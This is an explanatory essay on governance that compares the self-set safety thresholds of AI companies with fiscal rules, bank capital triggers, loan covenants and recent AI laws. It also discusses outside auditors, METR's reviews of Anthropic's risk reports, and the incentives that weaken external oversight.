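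Wolf Heinrich Reuter's *National Numerical Fiscal Rules* (2015) studied 23 rules in 11 European Union countries and found that governments complied in only about half of the years. But after a country introduced a rule, its finances tended to move towards the limit even when it didn't comply, so a limit may still restrain a government that often breaks it.

More cautious governments may be more likely to adopt fiscal rules, which would make the rules look more effective than they are. Friedrich Heinemann, Marc-Daniel Moessinger and Mustafa Yeter reviewed 30 studies in *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (2018). They found that rules appeared to restrain deficits and debt, but the evidence was much weaker in studies that tried to correct for this bias.

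Many fiscal rules include an escape clause, which works like a waiver. *The Return to Fiscal Rules* (2022), a paper by International Monetary Fund staff, reported that about 90% of countries with deficit limits exceeded them in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Few economists would have wanted governments to cut spending that year, but the exceptions proved hard to end. The European Union activated its escape clause in March 2020. Its economy had recovered to its earlier size by the end of 2021, but the war in Ukraine then became a new reason to keep the clause active, and it stayed active until the end of 2023.

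Germany has stricter arrangements. Its constitution limits federal borrowing, and parliament can suspend the limit in an emergency if it also adopts a repayment plan. The government tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, but the Constitutional Court annulled the transfer in November 2023. In March 2025 parliament loosened the limit itself, mainly to pay for defence and infrastructure. This required a two-thirds majority in both chambers, so supporters had to win over another party. They also held the vote in the outgoing parliament because they would have lacked that majority in the newly elected one.

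Governments can also satisfy a rule on paper by making optimistic forecasts. Jeffrey Frankel, in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), compared budget forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic by 0.2% of national income one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Frankel and Jesse Schreger later found that euro-area governments were especially optimistic when their deficits were already above the 3% ceiling. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent body made the forecasts.

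About 50 countries now have a fiscal council, an independent public body that checks budget forecasts or compliance with fiscal rules. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2019), by Roel Beetsma and colleagues, linked councils with more accurate forecasts and better compliance, although disciplined governments may also be more willing to create councils.

The findings on forecasts probably apply best to AI companies, which also have to predict what their models will do and how well safeguards will work. A company close to a threshold has the same incentive to forecast optimistically as a government above its deficit ceiling. But fiscal councils can work largely from public accounts, whereas METR had to rely on Anthropic for much of its evidence and couldn't publish all of it.

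The compliance figures are less useful. Because a deficit is a number, economists can count the years a government exceeded its limit, but an AI company can often deny that it has breached a threshold. Governments are also less likely to be overtaken by a competitor while they follow their rules. And an AI company may not be able to repair the damage from a single breach, whereas a government that misses its target in half of all years can make up for it in later budgets.

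## Limits enforced from outside the company

A board that requires notice before its rules are loosened can also repeal that requirement. Governments and lenders have set limits that are harder to escape, because the company needs an outsider's agreement to exceed them. How well these limits work depends largely on whether the outsiders enforce them when doing so also hurts their own interests.

### Prompt corrective action

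In the 1980s American supervisors let many insolvent savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to place each insured bank in one of five categories according to its capital and take stricter measures as that capital shrinks. An undercapitalised bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital. If its tangible equity (roughly, shareholders' money minus assets such as goodwill) falls to 2% of its total assets, the supervisor generally has to close it within 90 days.

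The bank's managers cannot waive any of this. The supervisor can choose something other than closure, but only if it documents its reasons and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agrees. The FDIC runs the fund that repays insured depositors, so a mistaken delay costs it money. (It also supervises some banks itself, and for those the second approval adds nothing.)

The financial crisis tested the system severely. According to *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. The fund should have lost very little if supervisors had closed these banks while they still had 2% equity and the banks had valued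 their assets correctly. Only 30 of the 569 were open, adequately capitalised and off the list of problem banks at the end of the period.

The trigger came late because capital is slow to reflect trouble. When a property developer stops paying, the bank may take several quarters to record the loss that reduces its capital. Nearly half of the 270 failed after no more than two quarters in the lowest categories, and another 25 banks failed without entering them. Silicon Valley Bank also counted as well capitalised until it failed in 2023.

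Supervisors could act before the trigger by downgrading a bank that was operating unsafely, even if its capital looked adequate. More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. But GAO found that in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before a bank hit the trigger or failed.

These results probably make the system look worse than it is. Only weak banks reach the lowest categories, and the figures can't show how many healthier banks raised capital early to avoid them. Supervisors told GAO that the system encouraged this and made closures more orderly. GAO still recommended that supervisors consider earlier triggers, because measures of bad loans and liquidity had helped to predict failures. Supervisors generally agreed but didn't add any, and in 2024, after Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, GAO asked Congress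 to consider requiring them.

### The capital conservation buffer

International standards written after the crisis include a milder rule that applies much earlier. A bank needs core capital, mostly shareholders' money, equal to at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that gives riskier loans more weight. The capital conservation buffer is a further 2.5%. A bank may use the buffer, but it must then keep more of its profit instead of spending it on dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses.

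| Core capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Share of profit the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| Above 7% | None |
| 6.375% to 7% | 40% |
| 5.75% to 6.375% | 60% |
| 5.125% to 5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |

A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, £6 billion of core capital and a £1 billion profit could pay out at most £400 million. The limit applies automatically, so nobody can delay it by putting off a declaration that the bank is in trouble. It also costs money to shareholders and highly paid staff, who gain most when a bank takes more risk.

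The first severe test came in the 2020 pandemic, when governments wanted banks to use their buffers and keep lending. The Basel Committee later found that banks with little capital above their buffers tended to lend less than others, which suggests managers were anxious to avoid the restrictions. In March 2020 American agencies redefined the profit to which the percentages apply, so that the restrictions would tighten more gradually. But three months later the Federal Reserve became stricter with large banks, temporarily banning share buybacks and capping dividends.

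### Loan covenants

A covenant is a condition in a loan contract, such as a promise that the borrower's debt will stay below four times its annual earnings. Suppose a company owes $360 million and earns $100 million a year. If earnings fall to $80 million, the ratio rises from 3.6 to 4.5, and the lender may demand the whole loan back at once. Lenders rarely do, because the company usually couldn't pay. They use the threat to get concessions, such as a fee, a higher interest rate or a cut in the company's spending, in exchange for a waiver.

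In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (2008), Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts compared companies that had narrowly breached a loan covenant with others that had narrowly avoided a breach. Investment fell sharply at the companies in breach, most of all where lenders had the least reason to trust the managers or found the business hardest to assess. The two groups may have differed somewhat, because companies near a limit sometimes adjust their accounts to stay inside it. The result is still good evidence that a breach gives lenders real influence.

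Lenders and borrowers also change their contracts often. *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts* (2009), by Roberts and Amir Sufi, found that the two sides renegotiated over 90% of long-term loans before the loans fell due. The reason was typically new information about the borrower's credit or prospects, or a change in market conditions, and rarely distress or default. A limit can therefore be revised often and still bind, as long as the borrower needs the consent of someone who will lose money if the revision is a mistake.

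This protection weakens when the lender is afraid of losing the customer. Credit Suisse, the outside party in its dealings with Archegos, had a contractual right to demand more margin but hardly used it. Protections also weakened across a whole market in the 2010s, when investors competed to lend to heavily indebted companies. By the end of the decade, most new American loans of this kind had no covenant requiring regular tests of the borrower's finances.

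No one is in quite the same position with an AI company as a lender is with a borrower, because the AI company's investors would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

### Risk appetite statements as a legal duty

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, leaves more of the decision to the bank. Its 2014 standards for banks with at least $50 billion of assets require a written risk appetite statement with quantitative limits, and the board or its risk committee must approve the statement every year. The bank must also have a procedure for informing the OCC of a breach, explaining in writing how it will resolve the breach, and holding people accountable.

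The bank still sets each limit, and its board can raise it. The OCC gets information and a chance to object. If a bank falls short of the standards, the OCC may demand a plan to correct this, and if the bank doesn't carry out the plan, the OCC must issue a public order. Demanding a plan is optional, though, and GAO found before 2011 that supervisors made limited use of this power.

In December 2025 the OCC proposed to raise the asset threshold for the standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would leave only the country's few largest banks covered. Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion of assets shortly before it failed. Another agency supervised it, so the OCC's standards never applied to it, but its collapse shows how much damage a bank below the proposed threshold can do.

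### What AI laws leave to the companies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, resembles the OCC's approach. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law does not specify, even in general terms, how capable a model may be before its developer has to hold it back.

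The law requires a large developer to publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, and to follow that framework. The developer may change the thresholds if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of the change. There is no waiting period, so a company could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later.

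New York nearly set its own limit. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. "Unreasonable" is as vague as OpenAI's "sufficiently", but a court would have decided what it meant. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, and brought the bill close to California's law.

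The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty on providers of the most powerful models, who must assess and mitigate systemic risks regardless of their own policies. Companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which fills in the details. Signatories write their own risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. They also commit to going ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, and they must send their framework and its updates to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

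| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | The company | The company | The company, within rules on form and coverage |
| May the company rewrite them? | Yes, with a published justification | Yes, as in California | Yes, but the AI Office sees the change and can challenge it |
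| Can an authority stop a release? | The law creates no such power | The law creates no such power | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The invented AI company earns $200 million a week, so its six-week delay would cost $1.2 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which the company takes in about every 50 minutes. The European maximum would be 3% of its $10.4 billion annual revenue, or $312 million, about a quarter of the cost of the delay. No fine on this scale would persuade managers who cared only about money to wait. An official finding that the company had broken the law might do more, because customers could leave and shareholders could sue.

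Only the European law takes away any of a company's power to waive a limit. Even under that law, the Commission can intervene only after the company has judged its own risks acceptable, and a release can go ahead before the Commission acts.

### The penalty for promising too much

When a law requires a company to follow its own policy, a stricter policy creates more ways to break the law. Suppose one developer makes the firm promise described earlier to have ten outside specialists test whether a model can help with pathogens. One specialist falls ill, and the company releases the model after the other nine find nothing dangerous. It has broken its policy and could face a fine in California. A competitor that promises only "appropriate expert testing" and hires two specialists for an afternoon has probably complied.

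A lawyer at the first company would advise it to write like the second. Raising the fine would make that advice more persuasive, unless the law also set a minimum standard for what the framework must contain. California requires frameworks to cover certain topics and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can still be vague. A stronger law would let an authority reject an inadequate framework, as bank supervisors can reject an undercapitalised bank's plan for restoring its capital.

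Companies can also write one policy for the public and another to comply with the law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 states that it, not the older Preparedness Framework, is the company's official framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of the framework the EU Code requires of OpenAI.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
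| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
| Manipulation | Not a tracked category | Covered, but without settled risk tiers |
| Safeguards | Specific guidelines for models with High capability | "Appropriate" to the model and its release |
| Highest cyber level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No automatic halt; development may continue if OpenAI finds the remaining risk acceptable |
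| Changes | Chief executive or a delegate approves; the board may reverse | Legal staff oversee; material changes go to a board committee and the Irish subsidiary's board, and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days |

The compliance document is better than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It covers much smaller disasters, and it requires OpenAI to publish reasons for material changes, which the Framework's amendment clause doesn't. The EU Code also made OpenAI address manipulation again, a year after the company had dropped persuasion from its own list, but it didn't produce a usable limit. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor misuse after release.

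The legal document is much less specific about safeguards. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex, it relied on a clause in the Preparedness Framework about misalignment safeguards. The new document has no such clause, so a similar complaint would now be harder to make. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek help from outside experts, whereas the EU Code normally calls for an independent evaluation unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

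None of this proves that OpenAI separated the documents to avoid liability. OpenAI explained in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, and a company may be more willing to set ambitious goals if missing one isn't illegal. GovAI notes that Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. The danger is that the promises the public hears about will increasingly differ from those a court can enforce. If a company then weakens its voluntary policy, nobody will have legal grounds to object.

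### The White House accord

The American government has asked for outside auditors without passing a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should control the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and use, and an internal team should check that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator should then assess them, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

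The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord's terms in much the same words and added that they included pressing ahead.

The first version had no dates, but the administration's AI task force met the companies (with SpaceX listed in place of xAI) on 3 December and agreed on some, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post.

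| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors' work has no deadline. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on 31 December, even if no auditor had examined any of its models.

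Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter audit rules, but her objection is still a good one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit an AI company, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them. It could also agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks, and customers might take a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

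Under the accord, the company keeps the power to waive a limit. It chooses the auditor, its own board committee hears the findings, and an unfavourable report has no automatic consequence. But the accord may help create organisations that can do these audits. According to GovAI, Anthropic had argued that broader external review wasn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Six large customers looking for auditors in the same month should attract some organisations to the work.

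### Who pays, who redacts and who publishes

The most detailed examples of outside review so far come from METR's work with Anthropic. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what the public version left out. When METR reviewed the report on automated research in May 2026, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

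Anthropic decides what to redact, but METR publishes its reviews itself. In its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also said it would publish again if Anthropic changed the report in a way that affected its opinion. Without that commitment, a company could obtain a favourable review and then alter the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers can't verify such a statement, but an evaluator that makes one falsely risks its reputation.

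METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access and computing credits. The auditors under the accord will presumably charge their clients, as accountants do. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment on how such payment affects auditors' honesty, conducted with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who reported that only 7% of the plants broke the limit on airborne particles. Independent measurements showed that 59% did.

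The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the pollution limit, and the plants began to pollute less. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered. AI evaluators' judgements are also much harder to recheck than chimney readings. But AI companies could easily copy the arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators.

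An evaluator that refuses payment still needs the company's permission to see its models, so it isn't fully independent. If it embarrasses the company, the company may not invite it back. A bank can't exclude an examiner this way, even though the OCC gets most of its funding from fees on the banks it supervises. A legal right to access models and publish findings would therefore protect an AI evaluator's independence better than a rule about fees alone.

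### When the outsiders are under pressure too

Banks have sometimes been able to choose their supervisor. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the OCC to the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency that also depended on fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for being lenient. Countrywide came close to collapse within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency. AI companies could favour whichever auditor or state is least strict.

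Supervisors can also be lenient without any interest in fees. State and federal examiners alternate on a fixed schedule at many American banks with state charters. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues used this rotation to compare the two on the same banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often, and banks in states with more lenient examiners were more likely to fail. The economists found no sign that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. The differences seemed to come partly from the examiners' concern for the local economy and partly from a shortage of resources.

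The American government has a similar conflict over AI. The task force that agreed the auditor deadlines is also supposed to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A body with both jobs may hesitate to object when an audit could delay an American company's most important product.

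Any supervisor may hesitate, so what happens in the meantime matters a great deal. The capital buffer keeps restricting a bank's dividends until the bank recovers or the supervisor makes an exception. But a bank with bad loans and adequate capital carries on as usual until a supervisor acts, and GAO found that many supervisors acted too late. All three AI laws let a company release a model while the authorities are still deciding. A legislature could reverse this by barring the release of any model above a certain capability until an outside body has approved it in writing. If that body hesitated, the model would stay unreleased and the public would not be exposed to it in the meantime.

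The United States already requires approval from the Food and Drug Administration before a new medicine can be sold. Since 1992 drug companies, which want faster decisions, have paid the agency fees, and in return it aims to decide by set deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The agency's staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, reviewers who can keep a product off the market may still approve it too soon to meet a deadline. An agency reviewing AI products would then need enough staff to finish on time or the freedom to finish late.
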